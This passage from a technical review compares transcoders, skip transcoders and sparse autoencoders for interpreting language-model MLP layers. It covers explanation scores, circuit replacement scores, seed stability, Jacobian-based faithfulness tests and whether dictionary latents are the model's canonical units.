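The evidence that transcoders get better explanation scores is much stronger on Pythia than on Gemma, where the baseline was weak. Pythia's SAE raised the model's loss by only 1.10%, less than the plain transcoder did, so it was not obviously broken, and the transcoder still scored 10.8 points higher on fuzzing.

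### Benchmark results

Paulo and colleagues also ran parts of SAEBench, the set of tests described earlier. The results, reported in an appendix, are less favourable to skip transcoders than the fuzzing scores are.

The sparse probing results were mixed across models and settings. In the Gemma rows with figures for both types of sparse coder, the SAE scores higher, even though those SAEs reconstruct Gemma's activations very poorly. A sparse coder can miss most of the variance and still have latents that pick out the properties in a benchmark, so probing results and variance explained measure quite different things.

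The absorption scores were noisy, and some were much worse for skip transcoders than for SAEs. Ye and colleagues found the opposite on Gemma 2 2B, with scores of 0.025 for the transcoder and 0.087 for the SAE, but the spreads were 0.12 and 0.17. Neither result is a sound basis for choosing a type of sparse coder.

Later work has made the probing result look both worse for skip transcoders and less important. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), Shabalin, who helped propose the skip transcoder, and Piotrowski ran 113 classification tasks on eight models, using only each method's single best unit for each task. The score is the chance that this unit ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The MLP's own neurons scored at least as well as transcoder latents on every model.

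Two of the eight transcoders had a skip path. On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip transcoder scored 0.802 and the neurons scored 0.847. On Gemma 2 2B, the scores were 0.780 and 0.851, the widest gap of the eight models. Using neurons takes no extra training, so there is little reason to use a dictionary that doesn't score higher on this test to find a unit that predicts a known property.

But a high probing score does not mean that a unit represents the property. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security". The best neuron for each pair scored 0.988 on average, but the text that activated it most strongly almost never contained the pair. For the trained dictionary, the top text contained the pair in 75.6% of cases. So the dictionary often had a unit for the pair, while the neurons almost never did despite their high probing scores.

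Interpretability also depends on how the transcoder is trained. For 2.6% of target pairs, an ordinary TopK transcoder on Qwen3 4B had a latent whose top text contained the pair, compared with 21.7% for a transcoder trained with a Matryoshka loss. Both had the same sparse probing score, so dictionaries with equal scores can still differ greatly in whether they have a latent for something specific.

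### The computation in the skip path

Because interpretability scores ignore the skip matrix, a skip transcoder could score well by leaving the awkward parts of a layer to it.

On Pythia, moving computation into the skip path does not explain why transcoder latents score higher than SAE latents. The plain transcoder has no skip path and still scores 85.4% on fuzzing, so the extra matrix can account for at most the last percentage point of the skip transcoder's score, which is small enough to be noise.

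The objection applies more strongly to the loss figures, because the skip transcoder's advantage there depends entirely on the skip matrix. Suppose the matrix alone explained 40% of a layer's variance, and the latents raised this to 80%. A table would list 80%, but half of that would come from a part nobody has interpreted. Neither the loss increase nor the fuzzing score shows this split. Reporting how well each skip transcoder does with all its latents switched off would show it.

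Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the lower error helps with circuit analysis. Their team included Paulo, Shabalin and other contributors to the earlier transcoder work. They trained transcoders on GPT-2 with about 131,000 latents per layer, using 100 million tokens, and evaluated them on 260 prompts.

Their main measure was the replacement score. A circuit graph traces the influence on the model's output back through the latents to either the input tokens or error nodes, which stand for what the transcoders failed to reconstruct. The replacement score is the share of influence that reaches the input tokens, so a score of 1 would mean that errors played no part.

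Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain ones at the same sparsity, as Paulo and colleagues had found. But on GPT-2, skip transcoders generally had lower replacement scores, except when very few latents were active. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that skip transcoders are not a clear improvement.

They suspect that the skip path carries errors forward from earlier layers. If x is the vector that enters an MLP, one can split it into a part h that earlier latents explain and a part ε that they don't. The skip matrix then writes

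$$W_{\text{skip}}\,x = W_{\text{skip}}\,h + W_{\text{skip}}\,\varepsilon$$

The sparse latents and the skip path both reduce a skip transcoder's error in reconstructing the MLP's output. Only influence through the latents raises the replacement score, since influence through the skip path is counted as coming from an error node. Adding a skip path can therefore improve reconstruction at every layer while a larger share of the circuit leads back to error nodes.

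On Llama 3.2 1B, the skip path also lowered the replacement score at a given reconstruction error, but it lowered the error enough that skip transcoders did better overall. Cross-layer transcoders did better than both on each model. The GPT-2 transcoders were trained on an eightieth as much text as those of Paulo and colleagues, so longer training might change the ranking. Because the results differ between two small models, I would not assume a skip transcoder is better for circuits without checking on the model in question.

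Measures of quality can also move in opposite directions on the same transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues further trained a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 so that replacing all the model's MLPs with them at once would change its predictions less. The change in predictions, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ), fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705. Unexplained variance barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.230.

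Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar disagreement when they replaced MLPs with a small selection of the MLPs' own neurons and a trained correction. Adding a skip path lowered the replacement's reconstruction error but did not bring the model's predictions closer to the original's. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the skip path did lower the language model's loss. Its benefit for prediction seems to depend on what else is in the replacement, and reconstruction error is a poor guide to the size of that benefit.

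### Differences between seeds

Paulo and colleagues do not report how these results vary across seeds. The same group showed that two SAEs with different seeds share only part of their latents, so a different seed might have changed the scores.

The random choice of latents can't explain the 10.8-point gap between the SAE and the plain transcoder on Pythia. If each average comes from about 500 latents, the largest possible standard error for that difference is about 2.5 points, which would require every latent to score either 0% or 100%. The difference between the plain and skip transcoders is only one point. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.9, so the data are compatible with no difference. This agrees with Paulo and colleagues, who claim only that the skip path does not harm interpretability.

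That calculation covers the choice of latents within one trained sparse coder, but not variation between training runs. Quirke and colleagues trained three seeds of each sparse coder on SmolLM2 135M, which gives some idea of this variation for skip transcoders. For sparse probing, the standard errors of the ordinary skip transcoder's averages were between 0.4 and 2.1 points at four layers. If fuzzing averages vary by about as much, a gap of 11 points would be too large to attribute to the seed, but many of the smaller differences in the benchmark appendix would not.

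The latents themselves change much more than the averages. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the seed, and looked for latents with a cosine above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder vectors:

| Latents in each transcoder | Latents with a match in the other run | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 31% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% |
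| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% |

Changing the task from copying to predicting therefore does not remove seed dependence. With roughly a million latents, almost none recur across seeds, although those that do are active more often than the rest and account for 13.7% of all activations. The runs used about half a billion tokens, far fewer than the Pythia experiments, and longer training might raise these shares, as it did for SAEs.

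An average interpretability score can be reproducible even if the latents are not, just as two surveys of different people can find the same average height. A fuzzing score of 86% describes what a training method tends to produce. A new run may well score the same with a mostly different set of latents, so the score doesn't guarantee that any particular well-explained latent will reappear.

### Limits of explanation scores

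Even a reproducible score may overstate how well people understand a latent. Quirke and colleagues picked a latent with perfect fuzzing and detection scores from a skip transcoder for SmolLM2 135M. Its explanation was "search" and related words used in the context of looking for something. When they read the example texts closely, they found several places where the latent did not activate on "search" or a similar word.

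The pipeline missed these cases because it draws its inactive examples at random. If a latent responds to only half of all uses of "search", the explanation "responds to search" will look nearly perfect, because random passages rarely contain the word. If the inactive examples were passages that contain the word but don't activate the latent, the scoring model would get most of them wrong. This problem affects both SAEs and transcoders, but it inflates the scores more for whichever has more latents that respond to particular words. Going by the human ratings from Gemma, that would be the transcoder.

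The way researchers average the scores matters too. A plain average counts every latent equally, however often it fires. Suppose 99 latents score 0.9 and one scores 0.5, but that one fires as often as all the others combined. The plain average is 0.896, while an average weighted by firing frequency is 0.70. The weighted average is closer to what someone would find when reading the latents active on a typical token.

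Quirke and colleagues found that this choice can reverse a ranking. They compared ordinary skip transcoders with binary ones, whose active latents all have a strength of 1. Binary activations were meant to stop sparse coders from storing information in activation strength, because many latents have a clear meaning only when strongly active. For example, one ordinary latent responded to Python docstrings in the top 70% of its activation range and to miscellaneous text below that.

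On SmolLM2 135M, the binary skip transcoders scored as well as or better than the ordinary ones on an unweighted average. When Quirke and colleagues weighted the fuzzing scores by firing frequency, the binary ones often scored worse. Some of their latents fired on more than half of all tokens and had no clear meaning, whereas no latent in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once stored in weak activations had moved into these very frequent latents.

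The reversal did not appear on the larger SmolLM2 1.7B, where the binary version stayed ahead in both averages. These are its scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1:

| Score on SmolLM2 1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

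This was a single run, and Quirke and colleagues still do not recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes because these coders reconstruct less accurately. They studied binarisation, not whether transcoders beat SAEs, so their results do not replicate the Pythia comparison. The results are still a reason to want frequency-weighted scores for that comparison, because a transcoder and an SAE with equal k and equal size have the same average firing rate but could differ in how many very frequent latents they have.

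The choice of examples also affects how transcoders compare with neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts for each of two units and asked which unit an eleventh text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when all the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activation strengths. Much of a transcoder's advantage over neurons therefore seems to be in its weaker activations, and a score based only on the top examples would miss it.

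Quirke and colleagues also tested whether latents with better explanations have more effect on the model's predictions. They sorted the latents of a binary skip transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups that fired about equally often in total, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token with each group switched off. Two groups with very high scores had a larger effect than the others, but across the rest of the range the effect was almost the same regardless of score. Raising the average fuzzing score from 75% to 86% makes a dictionary easier to read, but on this evidence it doesn't mean the latents account for more of what the model does.

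## Whether transcoder latents follow the layer's real computation

A researcher who explains a layer with a transcoder assumes that the latents are easy to explain, that the transcoder predicts the layer's output, and that it does so by the same steps as the layer. Interpretability scores test the first assumption, and variance explained and loss increase test the second. None of these measures tests the third, which is called mechanistic faithfulness.

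A transcoder can predict perfectly and still take different steps. In the earlier example, the layer writes v · ReLU(a + b − 1), where a stands for "this token is a year" and b for "this text is inside brackets". Suppose that a and b are always 0 or 1, and that every year in the training text happens to be inside brackets. A latent that reads only a then has the right strength on every training token:

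| Token | a | b | Layer: ReLU(a + b − 1) | Latent: ReLU(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word outside brackets | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word inside brackets | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year inside brackets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year outside brackets (not in the training text) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The latent has no error on the training text, where "years in citations" perfectly explains when it is active. But it does not depend on brackets, so it gives the wrong output for "In 1984 he moved to Leeds", and a circuit traced through its weights would leave out the connection to brackets.

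We can detect this without new text. On a year inside brackets, a small increase in b raises the layer's output but does not change the latent. The layer's Jacobian is the matrix of all such responses, with one entry for the effect of each input number on each output number. Two mechanisms can have the same outputs on a set of inputs but different Jacobians.

### A toy transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed that ordinary training can produce this kind of error. The layer he imitated computes the absolute value of every input entry, which takes two neurons per entry:

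$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input entry was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder with a sparsity penalty learned these neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. This repeated input, p, has 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a new latent that reads p and writes p:

$$p\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p \cdot x - b)$$

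With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, its activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it writes exactly p. This one latent does the work of three of the layer's neurons, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The ordinary latents for those three entries rotated so that they stayed off on p. The layer does not treat p specially, so the new latent reflects the transcoder's training data and not the layer.

These latents appeared only with both repeated data and a sparsity penalty, and their strength depended on the product of the two. Sparse coders for language models are trained with both, since web text is full of licences, cookie notices and other repeated passages.

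The Jacobian reveals the problem. On p, the layer's responses for the first three entries are the matrix on the left, and those of the memorising latent are the matrix on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each of the layer's outputs depends only on its own input, while each of the transcoder's outputs depends on all three inputs. Olah added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with random vectors to save compute, and the memorising latent disappeared. The remaining latents were still slightly rotated.

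Olah warns that a transcoder could get around this Jacobian-matching penalty with latents that have large weights and very negative biases, which change the Jacobian while barely activating. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian includes small responses unrelated to the active feature. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and the toy model cannot show how common memorising latents are in language models.

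A per-layer transcoder can also differ only so much from the layer's real computation, because it has to match the real output after every layer with only one nonlinear step of its own. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because their latents can write directly to later layers and skip the steps in between, as in the toy model of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

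### A language model with known parts

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which each MLP is sparse by design:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

The model has five layers and 256-dimensional vectors, and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active per token. Each row of V_in is the direction one neuron reads, and the matching column of V_out is the direction it writes. These directions are the correct answer for a sparse coder trained on the layer.

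The neurons are also fairly interpretable. A language model's explanations predicted their activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 66.7% for neurons in one with equally wide MLPs. On 15 of 16 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to recover at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word, with a median of 12.

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of one middle layer, each with 8,192 latents. For each neuron, they found the decoder vector closest to the direction the neuron writes, and averaged these cosines. The table gives the means over three seeds:

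| Sparsity rule | SAE error | Transcoder error | SAE match | Transcoder match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.0681 | 0.0237 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.0358 | 0.0094 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.0247 | 0.0068 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.0451 | 0.0099 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.0528 | 0.0361 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

Error is normalised squared error, so lower is better. The transcoder did better than the SAE under every rule, and its decoder match was at least 1.5 times the SAE's. The nearest of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.27 at most, so both methods matched the neurons better than chance. But even the transcoder's average of 0.709 means an angle of about 45° between a neuron's output direction and the closest latent. Its encoder vectors matched the neurons' input directions less closely, with averages from 0.422 to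 0.593.

Korznikov and colleagues point out that this setting should suit an SAE, because each output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list the same size as the dictionary. They attribute the gap to the training objective. An SAE can use any directions that reconstruct the output well, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce what the layer does across all its inputs.

Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Even an SAE with a perfect decoder must infer which eight neurons were active from the output alone, using one dot product per latent. Suppose the neurons write in random directions and eight are active at strength 1. The small overlaps between these directions add up to a false score of roughly 0.7 for the highest-scoring idle latent, so the SAE would often select that latent over the one for a neuron active at 0.5. A transcoder can avoid this error by copying V_in, which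 the layer uses to select its neurons.

This advantage is largest when the layer has the same form as a transcoder, as it does here. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on an exact match, because the transcoder also did better with different values of k and different sparsity rules. But all those versions have one sparse hidden layer that reads the input linearly, like the MLP they imitate. An ordinary MLP has many more neurons active at once, and no list of its correct features exists.

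The experiment also provides little evidence about skip transcoders. The layer has at most eight active neurons, so its output can vary in at most eight directions while the same neurons stay active. It therefore lacks the high-rank linear part that the skip path is meant to capture.

The model's small size is another limitation. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that it learns surface patterns and simple narrative conventions, not abstract reasoning or world knowledge. Larger versions may be feasible, since a model with k = 8 needed MLPs only about 2.3 times as wide to match the loss of one with k = 64 in their experiments.

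To see how a sparse layer changes when compressed, they also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the 8,192-neuron layer, with an error of 0.078. About 20 dense neurons carried 80% of a typical sparse neuron's activity, and each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. Training a transcoder on the dense copy would be a harder test than the original comparison. The right answer would still be known, but the layer would be much more like the ones people want to understand.

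### Ordinary language models

Real models come with no list of correct features, so the best available check is to compare the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for the MLPs of Google's Gemma 3 models, measuring the cosine between the two Jacobians on each token. For a transcoder without a skip path, the Jacobian is the sum of d_i e_iᵀ over the active latents, so one can measure how much any group of latents contributes.

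They found that the match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's came almost entirely from latents that copy a single neuron. In these latents, the encoder vector has a high cosine with the direction the neuron reads, and the decoder vector has a high cosine with the direction it writes. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of the dictionary but 63.8% of all activations. The whole transcoder had a Jacobian cosine of about 0.3 with the MLP. The neuron copies alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining latents reached only about 0.05.

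A sparse map cannot match a full Jacobian closely, so a cosine of 0.3 is better judged against the MLP's own most active neurons, using as many per token as the transcoder has active latents. Their cosine was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders' in late layers, and came close to the highest possible for any map of that rank.

The neuron copies also affect the model's behaviour. Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that copy these neurons, and removing their contributions lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

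The Jacobian test is good evidence that some transcoder latents follow the layer's computation. It is also a reason to distrust the rest until someone tests them, though it does not prove that they are artefacts. The test favours latents that copy neurons, because an MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons, and Olah's point about features spread over several neurons applies here too. For example, Gemma 3 4B has no dedicated neuron for "red" at layer 22. When it translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings are active, while the transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. The test also covers only small changes to the input, not the effect of removing a latent entirely.

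The evidence for cross-layer transcoders is more preliminary. In two open ones, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, latents that relied more on writing to later layers were less similar to any neuron. The correlation between this reliance and similarity ranged from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the layer.

### Whether transcoders depend less on the seed

If transcoders recover the layer's real steps, they should recover the same steps from any seed. Neither of the two EleutherAI papers tests this. Paulo and Belrose compared seeds only for SAEs, and Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with transcoders without varying the seed.

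There are reasons to expect either result. A transcoder has to match a function, not just a set of vectors, which should rule out some dictionaries. The sparse model above supports this. If two runs each have a latent with cosine c to the same neuron, and their errors are independent, the cosine between the two latents is about c². The transcoder's average c of 0.709 gives 0.50, and the SAE's 0.464 gives 0.22. Transcoders should therefore agree more than SAEs do, although a typical pair of latents would still fall short of the 0.7 threshold.

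However, a transcoder has the same sparsity rule as an SAE and a non-convex loss, and some ambiguities remain. In the "lion" example, the general and specific latents can split the "starts with L" direction in any proportion and still write the same sum. Predicting the layer's output from its input does not determine that proportion. It also does not remove the near-ties that Gerasimov and colleagues found in SAEs, where runs cover the same subspace with different latents.

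Shabalin and Piotrowski made the comparison directly. Besides the pairs of transcoders from the previous section, they trained two SAEs from different seeds on the output of the same MLP in Gemma 3 4B, with similar settings (TopK with k = 64 and 262,144 latents). The same matching rule gives these results at that dictionary size:

| | Transcoders | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that recur | about 8% | 4.8% |
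| Neuron copies that recur | about 89% | 83% |
| Other latents that recur | about 3% | 1.2% |
| Recurring latents that copy a neuron | about 62% | 76% |

The transcoders reproduced about 1.6 times as many latents as the SAEs, but more than 90% of each dictionary did not recur. The rows about neuron copies are only roughly comparable, because the SAE test uses a cosine threshold of 0.5 and only the direction the neuron writes. The comparison covers one pair of runs per method at one layer, so it is modest evidence that transcoders depend less on the seed.

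Much of the disagreement between seeds probably comes from latents that barely learned anything, because a latent that stays near its random starting point will differ between seeds. In the TopK transcoders, the encoder vectors of latents that copy neurons ended up nearly perpendicular to their random starting directions, while the encoder vectors of the other latents had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions.

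The choice of activation rule mattered more than the choice between SAE and transcoder. In a separate set of runs with 262,000 latents, about 67,000 (26%) recurred in a JumpReLU transcoder, compared with 28,000 in a TopK transcoder trained with the same code. Part of this difference comes from dead latents. Only about 83,000 of the TopK transcoder's latents were ever active on the test text, compared with 202,000 of the JumpReLU transcoder's, so about a third of the active latents recurred in both.

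The JumpReLU result also weakens the conclusion that most reproducible latents are neuron copies. Only about 13,000 of its latents copy a neuron, so at least 54,000 of its reproducible latents do not. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these, and they did not measure how well they match the layer's Jacobian.

Another of their experiments suggests that many different transcoders fit the layer about equally well. They initialised each encoder vector to the input direction of one of the layer's neurons plus some noise, instead of to a random direction. Training reached the same loss as usual, and faster. But 92% of the encoder vectors had a cosine above 0.5 to a neuron after training, compared with 11% after a random start. So transcoders with the same loss can differ in how closely they resemble the layer's neurons. Seeds compared under neuron initialisation could also agree partly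 because they began in the same places.

Shabalin and Piotrowski did not compare skip transcoders across seeds, although the extra seeds in Gemma Scope 2 would make that possible.

### What the skip matrix may contain

A skip transcoder's Jacobian also includes the skip matrix, which is the same for every token. Paulo and colleagues left analysis of this matrix to later work, including a comparison with a linear approximation of the MLP.

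Simple algebra shows what that comparison would reveal. Let z be what the latents write, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs. For fixed latents, the skip matrix with the lowest squared error is

$$W_{\text{skip}} = \mathrm{Cov}(y, x)\,\Sigma^{-1} - \mathrm{Cov}(z, x)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The first term is the best linear approximation of the layer, and the second is the best linear approximation of the latents' output. The first term does not depend on the seed, so if training has converged, skip matrices from two seeds can differ only because their latents do.

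The best linear approximation to a layer need not correspond to a separate linear mechanism in it. If a neuron's input u is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best linear fit to ReLU(u) has a slope of ½, even though the neuron outputs zero for half of its inputs. A large skip matrix could therefore reflect averages over many thresholds, as well as neurons that are nearly always on and so behave linearly.

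The skip path also introduces an ambiguity that plain transcoders do not have, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = u + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$$

Suppose a neuron reads w and writes v. One skip transcoder could copy it with a latent that does the same. Another could put the linear map v wᵀ in the skip matrix and add a latent that reads −w and writes v. Both have the same output and Jacobian on every input, so neither test distinguishes them, even though the first latent is active when the neuron is on and the second when it is off.

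A limit on active latents favours whichever latent is active less often, so a rarely active neuron should appear as an ordinary copy. For a neuron that is active about half the time, two seeds could easily produce different latents, with a decoder cosine of 1 but an encoder cosine of −1, which would count as unpaired. The skip path could therefore make a transcoder both more accurate and more dependent on the seed.

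## Whether dictionary features are the model's own units

Two skip transcoders can imitate a neuron exactly with different latents, so accuracy alone cannot show which dictionary, if either, contains the parts the model uses. The answer depends on what counts as such a part.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Other researchers also ask whether the units affect the model's behaviour and whether training put them there. That makes five conditions:

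1. Every run finds the same units, apart from their order.
2. No unit breaks down into simpler ones.
3. The list leaves nothing out.
4. Changing a unit changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits the unit's meaning.
5. The units come from what the model has learned, so a network with the same architecture and random weights does not have them.

Some of these conditions are easy to meet separately. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. It gives the same answer every time on the same data, and its components together reconstruct every activation exactly. An MLP's neurons do not depend on a tool's random seed, they account for everything the MLP computes, and later layers depend on them. Researchers at first hoped that neurons and attention heads would be the right units, as Leask and colleagues recount, but most neurons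 respond to several unrelated things. SAEs give more readable units, but may give up some of the other conditions to do so.

### The argument from seeds

Seed experiments test the first condition, and the argument built on them has two premises:

1. If a model has one list of units and SAE training recovers it, runs from different seeds end up with the same latents in a different order.
2. Runs from different seeds end up with partly different latents.

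If SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features, either the model has no single list of features or SAE training does not recover it. Seed dependence alone does not show which. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the second can happen. They trained SAEs on artificial activations made from known features, and the SAEs still differed on the 20 features that shared a plane. Seed dependence is therefore mainly evidence about SAEs, and is evidence about the model only if the training method would have found such a list if it existed.

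How far the second premise holds depends on the training method. Two TopK runs on Pythia's MLP shared 42% of their features, while 81% of the latents in a ReLU SAE on GPT-2 recurred in nearly every run. So the argument shows that a whole dictionary is not the model's list of units, but some of its latents may still be on that list.

The first premise assumes that the dictionary has room for all the model's units, or at least captures the same subset in every training run. It also assumes that each unit is a single direction. Someone who believes the model has real units can reject either assumption.

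### A long list that each run samples

Training runs could disagree even if every latent were a real unit of the model, because the model may have far more features than the dictionary has latents, and each run may find a different selection of them.

Paulo and Belrose found that 35% of latents had no counterpart after eight comparisons. This contradicts the simplest version of the idea, in which each run draws its features at random from one list. Every latent would then be equally likely to recur, and almost all of them would have had a counterpart.

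A version with common and rare features does fit. Suppose that 60% of each dictionary comes from a group of common features and 40% from a long tail of rare ones. If q is the chance that a rare feature turns up in any one other run, the 35% requires

$$0.40\,(1-q)^8 = 0.35$$

which gives q ≈ 0.017. Each run has about 13,100 rare latents, so the tail would hold about 13,100 / 0.017, or roughly 790,000 features. The estimate is very sensitive to the split. If the tail supplies 36% of each dictionary instead of 40%, it has to hold about 3.4 million.

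This version predicts that the shared percentage will first fall as the dictionary grows, because the common features run out and rare ones fill the added latents. With a tail of 790,000, it would reach a minimum of about 31% at roughly 150,000 latents. It should then rise, because two large samples from the same finite list must overlap, and approach 100% once the dictionary can hold the whole list.

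Experiments have found that the percentage of features shared between two training runs falls as dictionaries grow, but not that it later rises. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, the shared percentage was still falling at a million latents, where it was 2%. Those runs were short, and a larger model may have a longer list of features, so the result does not refute the idea that the model has its own list. But anyone defending that idea has to suppose that one layer has well over a million features, or else blame the training. Blaming the training means conceding that SAEs, as people train them now, do not recover the list.

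The latents that don't recur across seeds are probably not just rare units, because in GPT-2 removing them worsened the reconstruction much less than removing a set of recurring latents that was about as active.

### A core that recurs

Another reply is to accept that many latents are artefacts and keep the ones that recur across seeds. This fits the two distinct groups that Gerasimov and colleagues found.

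However, the size of the core depends on the method. For the same layer of GPT-2, it was 52% of a TopK dictionary and 81% of a ReLU one, and the number of recurring latents grew with dictionary size. If the core were the model's own list of units, these methods should all find the same core, or at least cores nested inside one another. Comparing the ReLU and TopK cores directly would test this.

A latent that recurs across runs can also be misleading. Gerasimov and colleagues print a recurring latent for words that start with the letter L, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in latents of this kind. Because absorption lowers the loss, many runs may well learn a latent that misses the same words.

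Directions outside the core also seem to help reconstruction, since further training moved some latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary to directions that recur less often. If so, a list restricted to the core would be stable but incomplete.

### Units larger than a direction

The third reply is that the model's units are planes or other subspaces, which different runs divide differently. Evidence that latents from different seeds cover the same region supports this, as do the curved shapes that Bhalla and colleagues found for weekdays and years.

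The reply works well for a small subspace with a clear meaning. If the unit is the plane that contains the circle of weekdays, two runs that span the plane with different latents have found the same thing. But the unstable latents in GPT-2 occupied about 500 effective dimensions out of 768. A region that large cannot be one unit and would have to be divided into smaller subspaces. This raises the original problem again, since there may be many equally good ways to divide it.

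Peng and colleagues argue that correlated activations are enough to produce a curve in a plane even when each feature has its own direction, so the curve does not prove that the plane is the unit. For example, if two features have perpendicular directions and strengths cos θ and sin θ, their sum traces a quarter of a circle as θ runs from 0° to 90°. Peng and colleagues also found small sets of latents that reproduce curved structures for dates and colour codes. To tell whether the unit is the plane or each direction, a researcher would have to find out whether later layers read the two directions separately or use only the angle.

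### Agreement without reality

Even if every run found the same latents, those latents could still fail the other conditions for being the model's own units, because all the runs share an objective and usually the same training text.

A method can pass the seed test just by describing its training data precisely, so changing the text is a useful second test. PCA, the clearest case, passes the seed test perfectly. But when Peng and colleagues compared the components it finds for embedding models on different collections of text, at most 15% had a match with a cosine above 0.7, and the median was 1%. SAEs trained on the same pairs of collections shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

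A sparsity penalty can also lead every run to the same wrong units. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. If the two directions are perpendicular and both features have strength 1, the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2 for the pair and to √2 ≈ 1.41 for the single latent. The penalty would therefore favour the nine combinations in every run with enough latents, and the runs would agree completely even though none of their latents was atomic.

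In practice, SAE features can apparently be stable across seeds without being the model's own units. Leask and colleagues are among those who found that ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 are stable across seeds, but they conclude that SAE latents are neither complete nor atomic.

### What larger dictionaries add

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues combined SAEs of different sizes, a method they call stitching. Because an SAE's output is a sum over its latents, it is possible to add up latents from two SAEs:

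$$\hat{x} = \alpha b_0 + (1-\alpha) b_1 + \sum_{i \in L_0} z_{0,i}\,d_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in L_1} z_{1,j}\,d_{1,j}$$

L₀ and L₁ are the latents taken from the smaller and the larger SAE, and z and d are their activations and decoder vectors. The constant vectors of the two decoders are b₀ and b₁. The weight α is the share of the combined latents that comes from the smaller SAE.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" adds one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the smaller SAE was missing that information, and rises if it already represented it, because the sum then contains it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses each latent's cosine similarity to the nearest decoder vector in the smaller SAE as a shortcut. On GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 mostly lowered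 the error, while those above 0.7 mostly raised it. The paper calls the first group novel latents and the second reconstruction latents.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" used eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two of Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. It converted the GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents into the one with 12,288 by moving through the sizes in between. At each step it first added the larger SAE's novel latents, those whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below a threshold. This lowered the reconstruction error but increased the number of active latents. It then swapped the remaining latents in groups. Each group contained all the latents from both SAEs that were linked by a cosine similarity above the threshold, so several specific latents might replace one general latent. On average,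 the swaps lowered the error further and reduced the number of active latents.

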